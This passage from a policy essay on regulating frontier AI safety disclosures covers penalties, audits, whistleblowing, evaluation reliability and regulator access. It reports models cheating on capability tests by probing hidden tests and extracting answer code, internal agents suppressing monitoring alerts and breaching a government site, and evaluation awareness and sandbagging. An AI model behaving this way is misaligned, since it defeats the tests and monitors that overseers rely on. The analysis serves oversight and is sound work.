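Suppose three of six developers have not tested their models, and the other three have risk scores of 0, 50 and 100. The regulator can't tell who has tested, and it assumes that an untested model has an average risk of 50. The developers with 0 and 50 file as before. The three untested developers and the one with 100 stay silent, so the regulator treats each of them as having their average risk, which is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4, or 62.5. The developer with 100 therefore does better by staying silent than by filing. The untested developers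 are worse off, because the regulator now suspects them of hiding something and treats them as a 62.5 instead of a 50.

The more developers test, the less a bad score can hide:

| Share of developers without a test result | Score the regulator infers from silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 52 |
| 50% | 62.5 |
| 10% | 87.5 |
| 0% | 100 |

A duty to file therefore needs a duty to test beside it. A filing duty alone can even discourage testing. Without any duties, an untested developer in the example is treated as a 62.5. If it ran the test, it could disclose a 0 or a 50 and hide a 100, so it would be treated as a 0, 50 or 62.5, an average of 37.5. Testing is therefore worth 25 points. Now suppose every developer with a result must file it, and all of them obey. Silence then means that there was no test, and the regulator assumes 50. A developer that tests can expect 0, 50 or 100, which also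 averages 50, and it has to pay for the test, so it may choose not to run it. Developers have other reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster, but the filing duty removes this one.

SB 53 partly shares this weakness. A developer that has not assessed the risks of its internal models has nothing to summarise for California, unless its own framework promised an assessment. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so officials there have more reason to be suspicious when a developer files no results. But someone still has to specify which dangers to test for and how often, or a developer could meet the requirement with an easy test.

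Officials can sometimes tell afterwards that a company had been withholding results. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* describes managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, and then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. Similarly, if an outside researcher showed that a model can break into a company network, and the developer published a three-month-old test the next morning in which the model succeeded only 10% of the time, officials would know that the developer already had that result when the researcher's finding came out.

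### How likely does detection have to be?

When silence alone doesn't give a developer away, the law has to make withholding expensive. Honest filing pays if

*p × F ≥ G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers the omission, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the developer gains by withholding. The condition treats the developer as a company that cares only about expected money.

Suppose the developer with a turnover of $40 billion gains $300 million by avoiding a four-week delay. The maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion, so the chance of detection must be at least 25% (300/1,200) for the expected fine to cancel the gain. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so even if a single violation were certain to be detected, the developer would still be $299 million better off. To cancel the gain, the attorney general would have to detect and prove 300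 separate violations.

The 25% is a best case for the regulator because it assumes the highest possible fine. If the developer expected a fine of $400 million, a third of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to reach 75%. Delay also weakens a fine. A developer that values each year's money 10% less than the year before's would treat a $1.2 billion fine due in five years as about $709 million today, which raises the necessary chance of detection to about 42%.

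Making the developer repay its gain helps a little. If it also had to pay the full fine, it would lose $1.5 billion, and a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Repayment without a fine can't deter anyone unless detection is certain, because a developer caught a quarter of the time repays, on average, only a quarter of what it gained.

Real companies also fear losing customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, and some of their managers would file honestly even if hiding a result were profitable. These pressures add to *F* or reduce *G*. They are probably the main reason a $1 million penalty has any effect on a company of this size, but a regulator can't set them or count on them.

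Honesty can also bring rewards. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that report safety information receive other developers' reports. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, developers that stay outside the Code of Practice may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Both measures reward developers for taking part, regardless of how complete their reports are.

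### Which filings should the regulator audit?

Auditing every filing thoroughly would be expensive, and regulators can often deter lying with fewer audits. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of lending, an investor can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. The best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the investor audits only a borrower who claims to be unable to make it. A borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain by lying, so the investor has no reason to audit him.

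In 1984, David Baron and David Besanko applied similar reasoning to a regulated company whose permitted price depends on the costs it reports. The company profits by overstating its costs, so the regulator should audit high reports and accept low ones. For dangerous capabilities, the regulator should be suspicious of low scores instead, because high scores bring stricter duties. A developer is unlikely to invent a high score unless it is trying to impress investors.

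Suppose a regulator receives 20 filings a year and each audit costs $2 million. Auditing all of them would cost $40 million. Eight developers report scores above the danger threshold, and the regulator doesn't audit them. If hiding a result gains a developer $300 million and the fine is $1.2 billion, the regulator has to audit a random quarter of the other 12, or three developers, for $6 million. If an audit finds a hidden result only half the time, it needs six audits. It should choose which developers to audit after the filings arrive, so that none knows in advance whether to be careful. If the fine is only $1 million, even auditing all 20 would not deter these developers.

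This policy is hard to sustain. If it works, the audits find nothing, and a budget committee may decide they are a waste of money. Once the audits stop, developers gain by withholding data again. A statute that sets a minimum number of audits each year would protect them better than relying on the agency to continue them.

### Late and disputed disclosures

In 2025 the argument was mostly about missing reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. No law set a deadline for either company, and both relied on labels they had chosen themselves. This is a good reason for a law to define which releases require a report.

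The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The law required OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

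*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. It had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It also conceded that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for autonomous work.

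Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. A court could decide part of it, the meaning of the framework, from the text. The rest depends on how good the substitute tests were and what the model did in them, and judging that would require the transcripts. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The delay in reporting the breach of Australia's Medicare portal is better documented. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics site and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it, OpenAI emailed an address that Services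 Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.

OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company should have given notice even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and was reviewing tests back to November 2025. The company told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

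Some of the delay went to checking the facts, but even an incomplete warning could have let the agency protect its site sooner. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office and lets them send the details later. Under a similar rule, with the five days counted from 12 August, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach more than three weeks earlier.

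Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The chance of detection was evidently low, so fear of a penalty doesn't explain well why OpenAI disclosed it. The company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and may have thought that a hidden breach would look far worse if it came out later. A developer under less scrutiny might have decided differently.

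The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only on 19 September. The agency's security chief also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A filing duty needs staff to monitor the address where reports arrive. The officials who receive a report may also have their own reasons to keep it quiet.

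California's dispute with OpenAI is about how much information the company provided. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026, and OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

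No court has tested the state's claims, and the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a company can give several helpful briefings and still withhold its logs. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence. But the parties could settle before much of that evidence becomes public.

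One of the strongest facts in California's case against OpenAI came from the company, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to tell regulators less.

The state could reduce its own penalties for a developer that reports an incident before officials learn of it. Suppose an incident would bring $200 million in penalties, officials have a 10% chance of discovering it themselves, and hiding it carries a further $1.2 billion fine. Hiding the incident costs the developer 10% of $1.4 billion, or $140 million on average, which is less than the $200 million it would pay if it reported, so it hides the incident. If reporting first halved the penalties to $100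 million, the developer would report. The discount shouldn't extend to compensation for victims, and it has to end once an investigation has begun, or developers would wait to see whether anyone noticed.

### Can employees raise the odds?

Auditors can look only at the filings they select, but employees know which tests the company ran. If 30 employees have seen a hidden result and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. That alone would meet the 25% condition in the example with the $1.2 billion fine.

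The developer can lower this chance by telling fewer people. If only five employees know the result, it falls to about 5%. Employees' decisions also aren't independent, because one visible act of retaliation can silence all 30. Legal protection works mostly by preventing such retaliation.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against the staff it covers. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. The EU's AI Office has an online reporting tool. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection for reporting AI Act violations since August 2026, but many people who test frontier models work in California. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised not to punish employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

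These protections depend on whom the employee tells. Kodama and Chen's summary of California law lists government bodies, supervisors and colleagues with the authority to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or campaign groups, which may be easier for a nervous employee to approach. In autumn 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed one such group, the Midas Project, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, says the company wanted to know "every former employee we had spoken to". Kwon argued that the timing of the group's formation raised questions about who was funding it, and Johnston denied any link to Musk. Whatever OpenAI's purpose, an employee who reads about this has reason to doubt that a campaign group can keep a name secret.

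California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. This suggests the office expects insiders to know things it did not learn through its subpoena.

Protection against dismissal may not persuade an employee to report their company if their shares in it are worth millions and they hope to work for its competitors. Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules offer a reward for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At 10%, a whistleblower would receive $120 million from a fine of $1.2 billion, but only $100,000 from a penalty of $1 million. California would therefore have to raise its penalties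 before such a reward could tempt many well-paid employees.

Employees can report only what they know about. In early October OpenAI disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent does this during a test and nobody notices, there may be no informant to protect, and the developer can file an incomplete report in good faith.

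## Can a regulator trust the numbers that are filed?

A developer can file all its results honestly and still leave the regulator with the wrong idea of what a model can do. The non-profit METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, at a 50% success rate. It calculated horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours from the same set of test runs.

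### One test with three results

METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks. It then has the model attempt the tasks, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as they get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. That length is the time a person would need, not the time the model worked (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

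METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

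An invented example shows why it matters how cheating is counted. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It solves two properly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20%, so the horizon must be shorter than 50 hours. If the tester throws out the six cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer than 50 hours.

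For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three methods gave these results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, though it might have solved some. Counting it as success gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that the prompts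 and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got three different numbers.

A developer could file just one of these estimates without lying. The 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour estimate would put it far ahead of both.

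METR still felt able to say that it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the lower "High" threshold. But METR based its view on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

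Changing the tasks can change the results, even if no one cheats. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task collection in January, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The models had not changed. A regulator that compared one developer's filing under the old version with another's under the new version would mistake part of this shift for a difference between the models.

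### The software around the model

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort (a setting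 for how much reasoning the model does) switched to "none".

Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. A regulator comparing developers would want the Standard score. To find out how dangerous a model could be, it would want a score from the best harness anyone has tried, because an attacker would look for that harness too.

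Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI used Astra's 99.9% in its launch announcement, and news sites then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the same harness, Astra's lead was 55 percentage points instead of 92, which is still a large improvement. A regulator would make the same error if it compared a score from one developer's own harness with another developer's score from a shared harness.

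### Faults in the test

A test can also be wrong in ways that neither the developer nor the regulator has noticed. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model proposes a fix, and hidden automatic tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes that used another name.

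These 82 problems make up 16% of the full set. A programmer who failed only these would score about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. Much of the gap between that model and 100% therefore reflected the test's faults.

The audit also found that parts of the test were in the models' training data, which raises scores rather than lowering them. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a memorized detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. Because the two errors shift scores in opposite directions, a regulator can't tell from an 80% score whether the model's real ability is higher or lower.

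OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had adopted it to track what models can do and to inform discussions of safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A regulator might well have done the same. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken.

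The scores could have raised suspicion, at least in hindsight. The best result on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed all 200 broken tasks could not have scored above 73%, so the best model must have passed some of them. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but by the agents' count these were only about 4% of the total. The other passes must have come from good guesses or from knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

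If a law had named SWE-Bench Pro as the official measure in March 2026, it would have been out of date by July. A regulator could keep its list of accepted benchmarks in a rule it can change quickly, and require developers to report any faults they find in them. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by studying the models' attempts alongside the tasks and their hidden tests, so a regulator would need all three to do its own audit.

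### How hard did the developer try?

A model may fail a task because of poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do, unless cheating, remembered answers or lenient grading have inflated the score. If elicitation was weak, the model's true ability may be far higher.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 when tested with the Standard harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game from its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings, without retraining the model, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

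OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled its staff and made the model look bad. A low score on a hacking test, however, is convenient for a developer, so its staff have less reason to look for a mistake. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to check disappointing results more carefully than ones they hoped for.

The regulator can't see this from the score. One developer might put 20 engineers on a hacking test for two months, and another might run it once over a weekend with default settings, and both could report 10%. It helps to know how the score changed as the developer tried harder. Here are two imagined models that both finish at 25%:

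| Token budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 10% |
| 2 million | 15% | 24% |
| 4 million | 20% | 25% |
| 8 million | 25% | 25% |

Model A would probably have scored higher with a larger budget, while Model B seems to have reached its limit with this set-up.

A model's score can level off as reasoning effort rises and still be far below what the model can achieve with a different harness. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, then 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three higher settings, according to ARC Prize. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%. An official who saw only the Standard results might have guessed that the model's limit was around 65%. A developer should therefore report which harnesses it tried as well as how much computing power it used.

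Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that how much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, testers only have to get more out of it than criminals could. This may be feasible, because testers can have a version without safety training and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the worry is that the model will cause harm by itself, testers need to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think it is currently unclear how a developer could show that testing has come that close.

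### When the model recognises the test

Even a developer that tries hard can get a misleading result if its model behaves differently in tests. Much of this requires evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) provides one of the clearest measurements. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and people were better at recognising tests in which an AI agent carries out a task than chat tests.

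Those models are more than a year old, and the researchers asked them directly whether they were being tested. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise. The evidence on newer models is less precise. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and saw it reason about the test environment, but did not publish a rate.

Models can also perform below their true ability in a test, and their scores would then look the same as if they lacked the ability. Transcripts can help detect this if the model writes down its reasoning. But Martino Lena notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring the model's reasoning as harder and less reliable than before. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (whether it tries to do what its developer wants) as the main safeguard.

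A filing that reports no cheating is hard to interpret, because the model may be better behaved or the developer's detection may be worse. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need to know how the developer searched for cheating and how often that method catches cheating that testers have planted.

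### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, want developers to state these problems openly. They describe the usual safety argument in four steps. The developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, tries to get the model to do the test tasks, and takes precautions if the model succeeds. If the model fails, the developer treats it as safe.

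Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last step is sound only under three assumptions. For the imagined hacking test, these are that the developer has thought of every important kind of attack, that a model that can't find the secret files also can't break into a real network by some other route, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. They find no method for predicting how long that interval would be, or whether it would exist.

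Under the paper's proposal, developers would publish a list of the assumptions with a justification for each, and outside experts would review it. Development would have to stop if the justifications were inadequate. The paper concludes that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that act on their own, so a regulator that applied this rule strictly might have to halt most frontier development at once. But a regulator could require the list without the automatic halt. If a developer couldn't justify an assumption, the regulator could require the safeguards that a worse test result would have triggered.

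The assumption that tests represent real tasks well needs particular scrutiny. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The same models do very well at programming, where a computer can check the answer.

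Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. Developers could use this to argue that test scores exaggerate the danger. They would be right that a high score doesn't prove a model can do messy real-world work. But Naam's argument doesn't show that a model with a low score is safe, since the model may still find a route to harm that nobody tested.

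Two honest readers can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating AI research with its models. METR reviewed a private version of the report, along with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who saw only Anthropic's conclusion wouldn't have known that the judgment was close.

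STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, came out the year after Barnett and Thiergart's paper and turns several of their concerns into items that a reader can check. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how human experts perform on it and how the results led to the final judgement. Its first version covers only chemical and biological tests and has no legal force, but most of the items would suit a hacking test just as well.

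Under Martino Lena's broader proposal for the EU, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a judgement that science alone can't settle, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers would state what they chose at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't prescribe the answer. The Office could then see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest. This would make filings much easier to compare, though the Office would still need the underlying records to check that developers had described their choices correctly.

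### What a filing should contain

For each important test of a dangerous capability, a regulator could ask for seven things:

| Item | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | A developer that reports only its most convenient run | Runs missing from the list |
| The scoring rule, filed before the first run | A rule chosen to suit the results | A bad rule, or behaviour nobody foresaw |
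| Transcripts | Cheating, looked-up answers, crashes and faulty grading | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Elicitation effort: staff time, budgets, harnesses and the score at each stage | A developer that stopped while the score was still rising | Methods that nobody tried |
| The exact model version | Results from an older or weaker version | Changes made after the test |
| Safeguard settings | Refusals that look like inability | Underperformance with the safeguards off |
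| A signed attestation | A knowing omission, if other evidence later reveals it | Honest mistakes |

The scoring rule should specify how to count refusals, crashes and cheating, and how many attempts are allowed. If 100 of the 360 failures in the imagined hacking test were refusals, counting them as successes, as OpenAI did for Astra, would raise the score from 10% to 35%. Fixing the rule in advance makes results comparable, but they can still be wrong. METR already had a rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still didn't trust the result. When counting such cases differently would change the score substantially, the developer should file the alternative scores too, as METR did with its three estimates.

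Developers could keep the transcripts and send the regulator only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The regulator would then choose which transcripts to read, and could check that nobody had altered them since the filing. Leaving the files with developers also reduces the risk of theft and avoids the legal objections to collecting everything on a schedule. In the hacking test, officials might read all 40 successes to look for cheating and a random 30 of the failures. If a fifth of the failures were really crashes, the sample would almost certainly include at least one crash.

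The record of elicitation effort is most useful for comparing how hard a developer tried on different tests. A developer that tried eight harnesses on the programming test in its advertisements and only one on its hacking test would need to explain the difference. The regulator still couldn't tell from the record whether an untried harness would have raised the score, and would have to run its own tests to find out.

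A model can change while keeping the same name, so the developer should also file a fingerprint of its weights to show whether two tests used the same version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. A filing with both sets of results would show how much of a low score came from the safeguards, which an attacker might get around.

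A senior executive should sign the attestation by name and confirm that the list of runs is complete. This makes it harder to explain away a missing test as a misunderstanding of the regulator's request. The executive should also have to describe how the company searched its records, because an executive can truthfully sign that they know of no other runs if nobody has looked.

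## What can a regulator learn by running its own assessment?

A regulator can run its own tests, or appoint experts to run them, instead of relying on the developer's. It then chooses the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the right to test models in either way. Most experience with government testing so far comes from Britain and the United States, where testers get only the access that developers agree to give them.

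### From the question to the report

A regulator that commissions an assessment first decides what it wants to know. In the imagined hacking test, the developer reported 40 successes in 400 attempts. The regulator would rerun the same 40 tasks with the same harness to check that 10% success rate, but it would need new tasks, a bigger token budget and a version of the model without safeguards to find out whether the model could break into a hospital's network. In July 2026, AISI described guidance for government institutes that likewise begins with the objective, then covers the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable.

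The regulator tells the developer which version of the model it wants, what access it needs and for how long. Once the testers have the model, they spend much of their time on elicitation, which means fitting the harness to the model, trying different prompts and raising the token budget until the score stops rising. They run the final test only after this.

Regulators also have to read the transcripts, because models cheat in government tests too. AISI found that every model it tested in its hacking evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

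Suppose the regulator reruns the 400 attempts and gets 12%. The difference from the developer's 10% could easily be luck. A result of 25% would be too far off to be luck, but the developer may still have been honest, because the regulator's testers may have found a better prompt. The developer should see a draft of the findings at this stage, since it might point out a fault in the harness or ask the regulator to cut a passage that would help an attacker. The regulator should decide which changes to make and keep a record of them.

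AISI recommends that the final report describe each test separately, including the elicitation used and the uncertainty in the result. It also recommends headline findings that non-specialists can understand, which matters if the reader is an official deciding whether to open proceedings.

### Three levels of access

How much the testers learn depends on what they can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. They match these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. Each level includes everything in the one before:

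| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary queries, versions from different stages of training, versions without safety training, visible reasoning, and safety filters that testers can switch off | The model's standing instructions and tools, a list of its safeguards, and statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
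| 2 | Further training on the testers' own data, and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | The model's internal calculations, which testers can inspect and change | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 is enough to answer many questions. If the public version of a model refuses a hacking task, testers can give the same task to a version without safety training and see whether it succeeds. The visible reasoning may show whether the model misunderstood the task, ran out of budget or gave up.

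The probabilities at level 2 make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, but the calculation would miss other wordings the model might use for the same idea.

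Further training helps testers find abilities that a model doesn't show in tests. In 2025 AISI compared ten ways to detect sandbagging in a game between two teams, one of which had trained some models to underperform. Training a suspect model on a single correct solution restored its full performance. But this sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so a jump in the score didn't prove sandbagging.

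At level 3, testers can look for signs of deception inside the model and try to bring out hidden abilities by changing its internal state. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators have used these methods only on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights needn't leave the developer's servers, since testers can work through a special interface or on site. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

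A regulator that wants to check a filing could reasonably ask for the internal transcripts first, even though they appear only at level 3. Reading them takes much less specialised skill than studying a model's internal calculations, and they bear directly on the developer's claim. Charnock and colleagues allow for combining access from different levels, but they warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. A hidden trigger planted in a model may be very hard to find through ordinary queries, however many documents the testers have.

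Any access order should list the items it covers, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for their level 2 access, which includes some of the model's internal signals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to logs, prompts and records of the tools an agent used, but not to the model's internals. A developer that had promised "grey-box access" could supply either and claim to have kept its promise.

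### Short visits and partial views

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators can only query the model and look at its answers. They also tend to get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluators saw.

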